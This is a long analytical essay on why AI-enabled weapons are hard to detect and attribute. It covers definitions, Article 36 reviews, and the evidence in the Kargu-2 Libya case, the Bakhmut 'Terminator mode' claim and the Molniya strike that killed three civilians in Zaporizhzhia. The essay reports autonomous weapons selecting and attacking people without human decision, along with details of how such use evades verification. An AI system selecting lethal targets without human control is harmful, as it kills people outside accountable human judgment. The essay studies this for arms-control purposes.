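# Undeclared AI in weapons: why it is hard to detect or attribute, and what controls could do

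## What counts as an undeclared AI weapon, and what has to be proved

An undeclared AI weapon uses artificial intelligence to guide itself or choose its targets, and its builder or user has not said so. The AI is usually modest software that has learned from example images to recognise a vehicle or a piece of terrain, and it runs on a computer small enough to fit inside a drone. The subject lies between arms control and international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Both fields have long dealt with hidden weapons. An inspector who gets into the right building can find a missile or a tank of nerve agent, but an AI weapon differs from other weapons mostly in its code.

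Two small attack drones can have the same frame, motors, camera and explosive charge. A pilot a few kilometres away watches the camera picture from one and steers it into a truck. The other flies without a pilot to an area its user has marked out, finds a truck there and dives at it. The two look the same from the ground, and a mechanic who took them apart might find the same components, since both may carry a small onboard computer. *Who Watches the New Watchmen?* (2021), a paper on drone forensics, lists hobbyist boards such as the Raspberry Pi as equipment to expect on both home-made and sophisticated commercial drones, where they handle work such as avoiding obstacles. Edge modules such as Nvidia's Jetson are more powerful small, cheap computers that run AI software inside a device without a network connection. Finding one in a drone does not tell the mechanic which program it was running.

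Nicholas Marsh of the Peace Research Institute Oslo told a European conference on non-proliferation that the difference between autonomous weapons and the generation before them "is in software", whereas other weapons are usually physical objects that can be monitored, FlightGlobal reported. Gubrud and Altmann argued in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that where a remotely controlled weapon can already find, track and rank targets and waits only for a person's "go", making it fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch. In other cases, it might take only new software. They judged it "virtually impossible" to verify that the code contains no such option, and thought that states would in any case find the attempt far too intrusive.

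They did see one consolation, which was that autonomous weapons of real military power would need extensive testing while running autonomously, and large-scale testing is hard to hide. This is a fair point about an army preparing swarms to attack major weapon systems, but a weaker one about somebody who wants a few dozen small drones to hit trucks. It is also weaker now than when they made it, because a builder can start from an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines.

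### From steering to choosing

Weapons have guided themselves in some way for a century. Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, begin their history with a light-chasing "electric dog" of 1916, whose inventor promised that it would steer torpedoes to their targets. In the Vietnam War, American bombs steered themselves onto bridges that people had chosen. Since the 1980s, the US Navy has had shipborne guns that detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human could. Horowitz and Kahn argue that it is more useful to ask how autonomous a weapon is than whether it is autonomous. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, similarly argue that because engineers can add autonomous functions to virtually any weapon, regulators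 should assess each function separately rather than treat "autonomous weapons" as a class.

At the low end of the range, software only helps the weapon navigate. A drone that has lost its satellite signal may use its camera's view of the ground to stay on course, just as it would if it were carrying parcels. Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target, often one that a person has already chosen. For example, the pilot marks a truck on the screen and the software keeps the drone aimed at it until impact. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to promote the laws of war, says that autonomy in navigation, or in "locking on" to a target defined beforehand, does not by itself make a weapon autonomous under its definition.

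An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision, a definition close to the ICRC's (2026). It attacks when its sensor readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore knows what kind of target the weapon will strike, but not which specific target.

Terminal guidance and target selection are harder to separate than these definitions suggest, and a group of government experts who meet under a UN weapons convention has spent years trying to define the boundary. Its draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no person intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the parameters of the target. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as their chair,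 Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting for the convention's *Seventh Review Conference*. Shortly before the adoption, he explained how the group understood its wording, according to the UN's automatic transcript of the session. If the attackers have themselves determined a group of targets, such as a formation they identified or four particular trucks by a bridge, they have made the selection. If they name only a class, such as any truck in a valley, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the weapon still fits the description.

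The chair added that the wording turns on what a system is capable of, whatever purpose its designers had. This has an odd result for the pair of drones. If the piloted drone carried the self-targeting program as well, with that mode switched off, it would count as a lethal autonomous weapon although a person flew it all the way. What a weapon can do and what it did on a given day are separate questions, and an accuser has to be clear which one the evidence answers. (States still dispute the legal definition, and in November 2026, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported, they made no firm commitment to rules.)

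Weapons anywhere in this range can have a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each target before the weapon attacks. The same recognition software can run with or without this approval, and a bystander watching a drone dive would see no difference.

AI and autonomy are also distinct, though people often conflate them. The ICRC counts landmines, which contain no AI, as autonomous weapons. A drone that uses AI to keep tracking a truck its pilot chose is an AI weapon but not an autonomous one. If its maker doesn't disclose the software, it is an undeclared AI weapon, though perhaps an unobjectionable one. Decision-support tools sift intelligence and propose targets to a commander. Horowitz and Kahn do not count them as weapons, so an ordinary shell fired at a target that such a tool proposed is not an undeclared AI weapon. Excluding these tools is a cause for unease because,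 according to Conn and colleagues, they may lead to many more civilian deaths, and rules written only for autonomous weapons would not cover them.

### Four facts an accuser needs

Suppose that one of the two drones hits a truck full of food, and somebody accuses an army of using an undeclared AI weapon. The accusation needs four facts:

1. Presence: there was AI on the weapon.
2. Function: the AI, and not a person, selected the target.
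3. Origin: who built, supplied or launched the weapon.
4. Knowledge: what those people knew about the software, and what they intended.

Detection means finding out that a weapon used AI, and for which function. Attribution means establishing who built, supplied or launched the weapon. Verification means checking whether a party is keeping to an agreed rule, so it requires the parties to have agreed on one first.

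Each of these facts can be true while the next is false. For example, investigators might recover a drone's computer and find recognition software on it without knowing what the software did. It might have kept the drone on course, held it on a truck that a pilot had marked, offered the truck to a person for approval, or selected the truck itself. Even finding a self-targeting mode shows only that the mode existed, because the user may have left it off. Gubrud and Altmann concluded that the weapon alone could not settle the matter. Showing that a person gave the command would require a tamper-proof record of the engagement, which in their scheme would be held by the state that fired the weapon. A weapon can also select its own target without AI, as a landmine does.

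Even complete knowledge of how the software behaved would not tell the accuser who was responsible. The boards are on general sale, the model may be a public download, and in a long war both sides may fly the same type of drone. The builder, supplier and launcher can also be three different parties, so a serial number that identifies the factory does not identify who launched the weapon two years later.

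Knowledge is the hardest element to prove, and the law depends on it. The expert group's draft text places the obligations of humanitarian law on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The ICRC likewise notes that a person always decides to launch an autonomous weapon, even though some people speak of the weapon as making a "decision". The accuser therefore has to establish what the people involved understood. The commander may have believed that an operator approved every target, and the company that wrote the tracking program may have thought it was for counting cattle.

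A bad outcome does not prove bad intent. Conn and colleagues describe weapons as assemblies of sensors, code and outside networks in which one fault can set off others, which makes it difficult to trace an unexpected result to its cause. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) adds that developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does, and that an enemy may tamper with it. In Buchan's example, someone alters the appearance of a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport. The destruction of a bus might therefore be a war crime by the side that launched the weapon, the result of a defect that no one had noticed, or the result of a trick by the other side.

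### What it means to disclose no intent

People speak of AI weapons built or used "without disclosed intent" in situations that have little in common except the lack of an announcement. In the most familiar case, a state stays silent. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) notes that governments and manufacturers are often vague about the AI targeting in loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving at a target, and about whether anyone has used them in combat without human oversight. A state may be vague to hide a capability or to make its enemies think it has one, which is one reason not to assume that every evasive answer hides a secret.

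A contractor's work may look civilian because, taken by itself, it is. Software that recognises vehicles in a video feed is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, so a traffic department and a drone unit might both want it. If the contractor writes it with a commercial AI system, the model provider (a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it) sees a request for vision code. Some AI laws set a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a legal duty applies to an AI model. These laws may not help, because such thresholds are aimed at very large models, while Horowitz and Kahn observe that AI running on the weapon itself calls for narrow, well-bounded functions.

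A supplier may also not know that its products will end up in a weapon. For example, a distributor sells a crate of edge modules to a trading firm, but the end user (the person or body that finally uses an exported item, as opposed to the buyer named on the order) is a drone workshop in another country. The distributor has concealed nothing, because it had no weapons purpose to disclose. A small group that buys ordinary parts from ordinary shops does have such a purpose, but it has no procurement office, no parliament can question it, and its purchases resemble those of a robotics club.

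### Why silence is usually lawful

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each state party to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". This duty seems as if it should bring AI weapons into the open. It applies when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a weapon, and more than 170 states are parties. According to the ICRC's 2006 guide, a state that buys a weapon must carry out its own review and cannot simply rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another state.

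The duty to review weapons also applies to software. Buchan argues that a material change makes an existing weapon "new" under Article 36. In his view, making an AI-enabled drone lighter to save fuel would not require a new review, but giving defensive cyber software the ability to pursue an enemy into its own networks would. By the same reasoning, a state that installs software on its piloted drones that lets them select their own targets must review those drones again.

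An accuser may not be able to see the review, because governments conduct it internally. The ICRC's guide states that a government has no obligation to publish its findings or share them with other states. It only has to tell other parties to the Protocol what its review procedure is. The guide records that most American reviews were unclassified and that the public could ask to see them, but Buchan finds that states tend to review in secret and often classify the result. The Protocol also does not prescribe a form for the review, so a standing committee or a single official may carry it out.

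Buchan also cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews. Others may do so in secret, but he thinks many parties are probably in breach. The United States and Israel are not parties but do review their weapons, the United States as a matter of policy.

A state that has fielded an AI weapon and said nothing about it may therefore have done everything that Article 36 requires. Its silence is not evidence of a breach, and outsiders have no right to see the document that would show one. The expert group's December 2025 draft would change little. Under it, states should conduct reviews and are encouraged to exchange their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial confidentiality. Telling the two drones apart would require their source code, and Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, stated for the record in September 2026 that the group's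 final report should not be read as requiring a state to share source code.

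## What reports and testimony showed in Libya and near Bakhmut

Because governments keep their weapons reviews private, much of what the public knows about undeclared AI weapons comes from accounts by soldiers, officials, salesmen, and the experts who question them. News outlets have presented each of two such accounts as the first case of an AI weapon killing people on its own. In one, UN experts described a Turkish drone in Libya in 2020. In the other, a Ukrainian drone maker described a test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in 2024.

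### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In April 2019, forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of Libya's UN-recognised government. Turkey backed the government and sent it air defences, artillery and drones in breach of a UN arms embargo. The Libyan case rests on a few sentences in the 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), written by the six-member UN panel that monitored the embargo for the Security Council.

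The Panel wrote that during an offensive the government announced on 27 March 2020, drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. These were either unmanned combat aerial vehicles, the larger drones that crews fly remotely, "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, giving them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself by machine vision.

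On its own, the "or" could mean that remotely flown drones did all the hunting. But in the next paragraph, the Panel wrote that both kinds of weapon continually harassed the retreating units, so it evidently believed that Kargu-2s took part. It did not say that they did so without a pilot. A drone that can attack without a data link may still have one, and its crew may be using that link.

The Panel also did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The phrase "significant casualties" in the second paragraph refers to the Pantsir S-1, an air-defence system on Haftar's side. The Panel gave no place or date for any Kargu-2 strike. News stories put the attack in March 2020, when the government announced its offensive, but the Panel placed the pursuit some time afterwards and recorded that it identified the delivery of Kargu-2s on 27 May.

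The Panel's report gives no separate source for its statement that the drones needed no operator. One footnote covers the report's whole account of how embargo breaches had changed the war. It lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, a policy brief, a think tank article, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary.

Elsewhere, the Panel was far more exacting. When it suspected an airline of flying military cargo to Haftar, it compared the documents for one flight out of Abu Dhabi. The air waybill named a foundation in Egypt as the recipient, while the cargo manifest named a unit of the United Arab Emirates' armed forces. For explosive attacks on civilians, the Panel required at least three kinds of evidence from a list that began with two eyewitnesses or victims. Such documents and witnesses can show that a weapon arrived or that a building was hit,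 but they are much less useful for showing which mode a drone was in.

One of the confidential military sources may have known that. The Panel kept some evidence in secure UN archives to protect the people who had supplied it, so the missing footnote does not prove that it had no evidence. But readers cannot assess a confidential source, and the two sides that might have helped provided little information. Turkey left some of the Panel's questions about arms supplies unanswered, and the Panel found its other answers lacking in detail. The liaison officer for Haftar's army, whose men had faced the drones, answered none of the Panel's letters. The experts travelled to Libya in late November 2020, some months after the retreat.

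### The denials

Turkey's defence industry chief, Ismail Demir, rejected the allegation. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for issuing the final order and that a person controls the drone's approach to the target. He conceded, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." The EurAsian Times reported that STM's head, Ozgur Guleryuz, told reporters the company used autonomy only for navigation and for "differentiating humans, animals, vehicles".

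These denials leave gaps. Demir described Turkish military procedure, whereas the Panel described an offensive by Libyan forces with Turkish advisers. A drone that can tell a human from an animal already has much of what it needs to select a human target. STM had also advertised that onboard machine learning let the Kargu-2 "effectively respond" to targets such as a vehicle or a person. James Vincent of The Verge quoted this claim in an article that Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on humanitarian law.

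UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published the essay *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, which also appeared in Defense One (2021). It argues that a contractor's boasts about AI are often about as credible as a malign actor's assurance that a human is always in the loop. It adds that even honest observers on the ground could hardly have told whether the drones had an operator. One of Haftar's soldiers could have sworn truthfully that a quadcopter chased his truck without knowing whether anyone was watching him through its camera.

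UNIDIR guessed that the drones could pick out moving objects on video, and perhaps tell people from cars, but lacked the more elaborate abilities that people associate with autonomous weapons. If they only locked onto targets and tracked them, they were more like heat-seeking missiles, and the Panel's label may have been wrong even if its facts were right. By the UN expert group's test of capability, however, a Kargu-2 with a self-targeting mode would deserve the label even if a pilot flew every sortie.

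### How a qualified passage became a first kill

The passage attracted little attention until Zachary Kallenborn, who studies unconventional weapons, wrote about it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in May 2021. He wrote that if anyone had died in an autonomous attack, it would probably be the first known case of an AI-based autonomous weapon killing somebody. He later said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people".

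Some news coverage played down the uncertainty about what had happened. Connecticut Public (2021) put "first battlefield killing" in the headline of an NPR story whose text warned that the Panel had not explicitly said that anyone was killed. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* opens by stating as fact that a drone able to choose its own targets attacked soldiers, and only then adds "if confirmed". CNET's version of the quotation, preserved in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, left out the piloted aircraft and the "or", so it attributed the hunting to autonomous weapons alone. MalaysiaNow (2021) printed the same truncated sentence.

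Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reported that Kallenborn thought the Panel had strongly implied deaths, with the phrase "significant casualties" as the evidence. In the Panel's report, that phrase describes air-defence systems, which removes the main textual support for the claim that the Panel had hinted at a kill. The phrase is easy to misread because the Panel's sentence begins with "These", and even Vincent's article, which was written to temper the story, applied it to Haftar's forces in general. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London whom Vincent interviewed, gave another reason for doubt. He said the same fighting involved long-range missiles and howitzers, so it would be hard to attribute any particular death to a drone.

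Later accounts credited the UN with statements that do not appear in the Panel's passage on the Kargu-2. The Observer (Uganda) said the Panel had reported "swarm attacks". Editorji relayed a story in which the drone attacked one soldier without any command while in a "highly efficient autonomous mode", a phrase supposedly from a UN document. The same item carried STM's claim that at least 20 countries were interested in buying the Kargu, so a disputed allegation was also helping to advertise the drone.

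Some readers kept to the report's wording. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu wrote only of a "possible use" of autonomous weapons. He thought the debate over who was the first person killed by one was misguided because it distracted from whether such a drone could recognise a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender.

### "Terminator mode" near Bakhmut

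Five years later, the claim came from the side that said it had launched the drones. New Scientist published the story on 10 June 2026. The summary in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) attributes the claim to "a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry". That figure was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone company Aero Center.

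By Kokhanovskyy's account, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut. The drones flew to a chosen area on pre-programmed instructions, then switched to a setting called "Terminator mode". Nobody had a video feed or any other link to them. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. The reported toll was two Russian soldiers in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), and Toggweiler's *Ukraine* adds a destroyed truck.

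If this is accurate, it is a much clearer case than Libya. The people who launched the drones would have named an area and left the software to find targets inside it, which is close to the textbook description of an autonomous weapon. The sophistication of the software would also matter less, because a machine told to attack everything in an area needs little ability to discriminate between targets. Avoiding civilian casualties would depend on the humans having picked an area with no civilians in it.

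Kokhanovskyy had reasons to tell the story. He makes drones and supplies drone technology, and he was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*. He benefits if people believe Ukrainian industry reached full autonomy first, and the embassy might welcome that impression too. But the story also raises awkward questions for Ukraine. Its rules now bar fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, Small Wars Journal noted, and its military maintains that it follows humanitarian law. This makes it somewhat less likely that he made up the whole episode at an embassy event, though it does little to support the details.

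It is also unclear how close he was to the events. AvBrief describes the drones as his, in a trial that his company has not repeated. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* reports him saying that his present company took no part, but that he has first-hand information about the project. Both accounts might be true if he worked elsewhere in 2024. Still, the weight his testimony deserves depends heavily on whether he built the drones, stood beside the launch crew or heard about the trial from a colleague.

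The coverage rests on that account. In August, two months after the interview, Small Wars Journal was still writing "if confirmed". The drones sent nothing back, which makes the test striking but also hard to check. Somebody must have learned of the two deaths another way, perhaps from a second drone overhead or from Russian radio traffic. Dated footage from a second drone would be stronger evidence than more interviews, but it would prove only that a drone struck the men. Establishing who or what chose them would still depend on the crew's account.

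Qualifications dropped out of the coverage faster than they had in 2021. On 11 June, the day after New Scientist's report, an entry in the OECD's international incident database, *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), called the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing human deaths in combat. The entry is labelled as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view, but someone searching for precedents may well notice the word "confirmed" first. Wilkins also used the word in a headline, *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, though the only basis for it was one man's statement. German coverage was more cautious. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) wrote that a weapons producer "claims" the threshold has been crossed.

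By November the claim was part of the debate over a treaty. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) urged governments to negotiate, arguing that machines of this kind had already killed soldiers near Bakhmut and linking to New Scientist and Ars Technica. He used "probably" only about whether this was the first time, not about whether it had happened. The case for new rules does not depend on the Bakhmut story, and relying on it weakens the case because opponents can call the story unproven.

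### What a witness can know

The UN experts were not selling drones, but they were outsiders, and they did not publish how they knew what the crews had programmed. Their evidence is fairly good on the presence of the Kargu-2 in Libya and on Turkey as its supplier, but thin on how the weapon functioned, which is what made the passage famous. Kokhanovskyy claimed inside knowledge of how the weapons functioned and what their users intended, but he gave outsiders very little to test. His account is not more reliable merely because nobody has denied it as firmly as Demir denied the Panel's. An accused government has an obvious motive to deny, and a boast about one's own side may go unchallenged because outsiders have no evidence against it.

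Witnesses know different things. Someone under attack can give the time, the place, the type of drone and the injuries. An engineer can describe what the software could do, and an official can describe the rules the crew was supposed to follow, which is roughly what Demir did. Only the people who launched the drone can say which mode they set, whether they had a picture from its camera, and whether anyone approved the target. They may also have reasons to lie. A crew that has hit the wrong people might say that a person was in control, to show that it followed the rules, or that the machine chose the target, to shift the blame.

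If the crew members are honest and, questioned separately, all say that they had no link to the drone after launch, investigators could be fairly sure that no person selected the target at the moment of attack. They would still not know how the software classified the target, or why the drone dived at one man and not another, since nobody was watching. Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes a similar point about drones that fly on after jamming cuts them off from their pilots, arguing that it becomes impossible to verify what they saw or targeted, even after the strike. If any record of that moment survives, it is probably in the drone's memory, and investigators would first have to recover the drone.

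## What investigators can read from wreckage

Armies lose small drones in enormous numbers, and some come down without exploding. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) argues that arms control inspectors should take advantage of this by examining weapons during or after combat to judge whether somebody has broken the rules. The essay draws on *Sherlock Drone*, an article by Kallenborn and Plichta in the journal of RUSI, a British defence institute. Inspectors have traditionally looked at how states make and acquire weapons, because nuclear, chemical and biological weapons all need special materials, equipment and skills. Kallenborn proposes this change because a simple autonomous weapon needs only basic programming skills, and hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

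### What a recovered drone may hold

The computer is often the easiest part to identify, because edge modules are commercial products and a manufacturer can recognise its own from a photograph. Finding one shows that the drone could have run recognition software, but not what the software did. Kallenborn points out that even a drone with a specialised AI chip may have a human "on the loop", meaning the software decides on targets while a person supervises and can overrule it.

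A missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was flying the drone by radio, because the drone needs one to send its camera picture to a pilot and receive commands. Kallenborn regards an apparent inability to receive remote input as strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously. But some drones are controlled through a fibre-optic cable that trails back to the pilot, and others fly to coordinates entered before launch, without the software selecting a target.

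An antenna or modem shows only that a pilot could have taken part. In January 2026, the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, the country's military intelligence service, published its examination of a Geran-2 (the Russian name for the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 attack drone) that carried an anti-aircraft missile. From the camera and modem, the service concluded that the modification was meant to let an operator control the drone by hand in real time (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals details of Russian drone carrying Verba anti-aircraft missiles*, 2026). The conclusion is careful because it concerns what the designers intended and leaves open what happened on a particular flight.

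Many drones also store pictures. Some are photographs of the terrain, loaded before the flight, that the software compares with the camera's view to stay on route. Investigators can learn from these how the drone navigated and perhaps where it was going, but not who chose the target. Footage from the drone's own camera would be more useful because it would show what was in view before the dive.

*Drone forensics* (Mistry and Sanghvi, 2021), a guide for police, explains that investigators can recover a drone's route, take-off and landing points, photographs and video from its storage and logs. If a log also recorded incoming commands, it could come close to settling whether a pilot was involved. A log with no commands in the last minute would mean that nobody had approved the target in that minute, though somebody might have chosen it before launch.

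The most informative thing investigators can recover is software they can read. They need the list of categories that the recognition model has learned to tell apart, such as "river" or "military truck". They also need the separate instructions that determine what the drone does when the camera's view matches a category, such as alerting an operator, correcting its course or diving, because the list alone would look much the same in a reconnaissance drone and in an autonomous weapon.

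### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

Ukrainian investigators say they recovered software of this kind in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine. Russia had been testing autonomous drones there since May 2026, according to Ukrainian claims recounted in Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The drone was the Molniya ("Lightning"), which is small and winged and looks like a model aeroplane. Defenders near the city first shot down Molniyas with AI components in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026).

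On 1 July, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who was advising Ukraine's defence minister, wrote that a Molniya drone with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer, had struck an important site. He called this a bad sign and asked Ukrainians to report similar finds, InternetUA's *Це поганий знак": "Флеш" виявив нову модифікацію російського дрона "Молнія* (2026) reported. Two days later he described mass use of the drones in Zaporizhzhia and warned that drone detectors did not work against them, according to 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026). At that stage, no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip the recovered Molniya contained, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted.

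On 6 July, a group of about six Molniyas flew at the city. One descended towards a gas station, failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded, killing three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

The public learned of the AI's role seven weeks later, when the New York Times published *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Its sources were Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that had examined wreckage from this strike and others. They said Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station. Once it was close, the software picked the exact object to hit, most likely the propane tanks, because its makers had trained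 it to recognise such tanks.

The investigators reached this conclusion in stages. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the six transmitted radio signals in flight. A pilot flying by radio needs the drone to send back a picture, so the lack of signals was a second reason to think that nobody was flying them, and it was partly independent of the wreckage. Inside the drones, investigators found Jetson Orin modules, the more recent of Nvidia's small AI computers. These facts led air defence commanders to suspect an autonomous system.

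These findings did not yet rule out a drone that flew to fixed coordinates and used its computer only to navigate. But Ukrainian officials said the module was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course. They could also examine code that showed which types of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack. A drone that only flew to fixed coordinates would not need to recognise targets such as propane tanks.

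This is the best-documented case so far of software picking a target without a pilot, but some parts of it are better supported than others. The drone that killed three people blew up. Officials told Kramer that some of the AI-guided drones had failed to detonate and stayed intact, and they showed his colleagues debris from two such drones. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. The Insider's summary places the Jetson computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones, whereas Kramer says a readable module came from the attack itself. If The Insider is right, the conclusion about the fatal drone depends on the assumption that it was the same as the others. That is reasonable for drones of one model launched at one city in one campaign, but investigators should say that it is an assumption.

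The drone also crashed into a wall before reaching its target, so "most likely propane tanks" is an inference from its heading and training. If it was already turning towards a particular tank, a stored video or log might have shown this. Kramer's sources mention terrain images and code but no such record.

It is also unclear how much the operators left to the software. They chose the station, so it is misleading to say without qualification that no person chose the target. If an operator picked out the tanks on an aerial photograph and loaded software to find them, a person selected the target and the software provided terminal guidance without a pilot. If the operator entered only the station's location and left the software to dive at any pump or tank it recognised there, the software made the final selection.

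Ukrainian officials describe something closer to the latter, but a list of target types would fit either. The chair of the UN expert group would say the attackers made the selection if the target was four particular trucks by a bridge, and the system made it if the target was any truck in a valley. One gas station falls between his examples. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects", which does not settle the question either.

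The evidence best supports the claim that no pilot guided the drone in its last seconds. It is plausible that software selected the object, but this finding depends on Ukrainian officials' reading of the code.

### What reporters could check

Those officials are on one side of the war. They have reasons to present Russia as a state that sends killer robots against civilians, and their government uses finds of Western electronics to argue for tighter sanctions. But they let outsiders see the hardware, which limited what they could invent. The reporters photographed the computers inside the two drones and sent the pictures to Nvidia, which confirmed that they showed a Jetson Orin, though it had no obvious interest in doing so. It said that it did not sell the module in Russia but that resellers offered it widely.

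The reporters established that two recovered drones contained edge modules. They did not report reading the code themselves, and Kramer attributes every claim about it to officials. A neutral laboratory could copy the software from an intact module and run it on pictures of tanks, houses and people to see which ones would make the drone dive. Investigators would still have to prove that the module came from the drone in question and that nobody had altered its contents.

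Ukraine's own tests make a purely propagandistic motive less likely. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, told the New York Times in July that Ukraine had also tested a fully autonomous system, and Meduza reports that the tests took place in Russian-annexed Crimea. A government testing such weapons has less to gain from convincing the world that they are uniquely wicked, though it could still gain from a story about civilian deaths.

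Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killing civilians. She also considered the Nvidia computer the strongest evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Its strength is that outsiders have verified it, but it is weak evidence of autonomy because Russia had been putting the same modules into weapons with pilots. The code is much better evidence if officials have described it correctly, but outsiders have not verified it.

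The qualifications again disappeared as the story spread. The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, stated the finding as fact. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) described a drone that "independently selected and struck a gas station", and called this one of the first confirmed cases of its kind. But by Ukraine's own account, people selected the station and the drone hit a wall.

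In September the Russian outlet Lenta.ru's *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ* (2026) reported that Molniyas were using AI to find and hit targets on their own. Lenta.ru was repeating Beskrestnov's words from a Telegram channel, so its report is not Russian confirmation of the story.

### Modules with no established function

Investigators had been finding these computers in Russian weapons for years before the Zaporizhzhia strike, generally without learning what the computers did. In 2023, Ukrainians took apart a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, and found an older Nvidia module, the Jetson TX2. Faragasso analysed the published images for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, in *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*.

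He writes in his key findings that the module lets the drone "autonomously seek and track specific objects alone or in groups". In the detailed discussion he is more cautious, describing the Lancet's AI abilities as "purported" and writing that Russian designers could program the module to identify potential targets better and relay that information to an operator on the ground. A crew of two launches the drone and an operator controls it. Photographs of a circuit board cannot show which account is right, so the claim in the key findings is much stronger than the evidence supports.

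The V2U, which Russia was using on the Sumy front in northeastern Ukraine by mid-2025, is a harder case. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Defence Intelligence of Ukraine stated flatly that the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets autonomously. Its Chinese minicomputer was built around a Jetson Orin, and it could send and receive data over a mobile phone network with a Ukrainian SIM card. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reported that it presumably navigated by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain.

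Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* noted that a pilot could also use the mobile link to fly the V2U onto a target by hand. The V2U therefore poses the same problem as the Kargu-2 in Libya, which could fly with or without a person in control. Calibre Defence added that it was unclear what the drones had been trained to attack. Software can easily recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers because they look like nothing else on a battlefield. But both armies move many of their troops in civilian cars, and software could hardly tell a soldier's car from a farmer's unless it detected uniformed men getting in.

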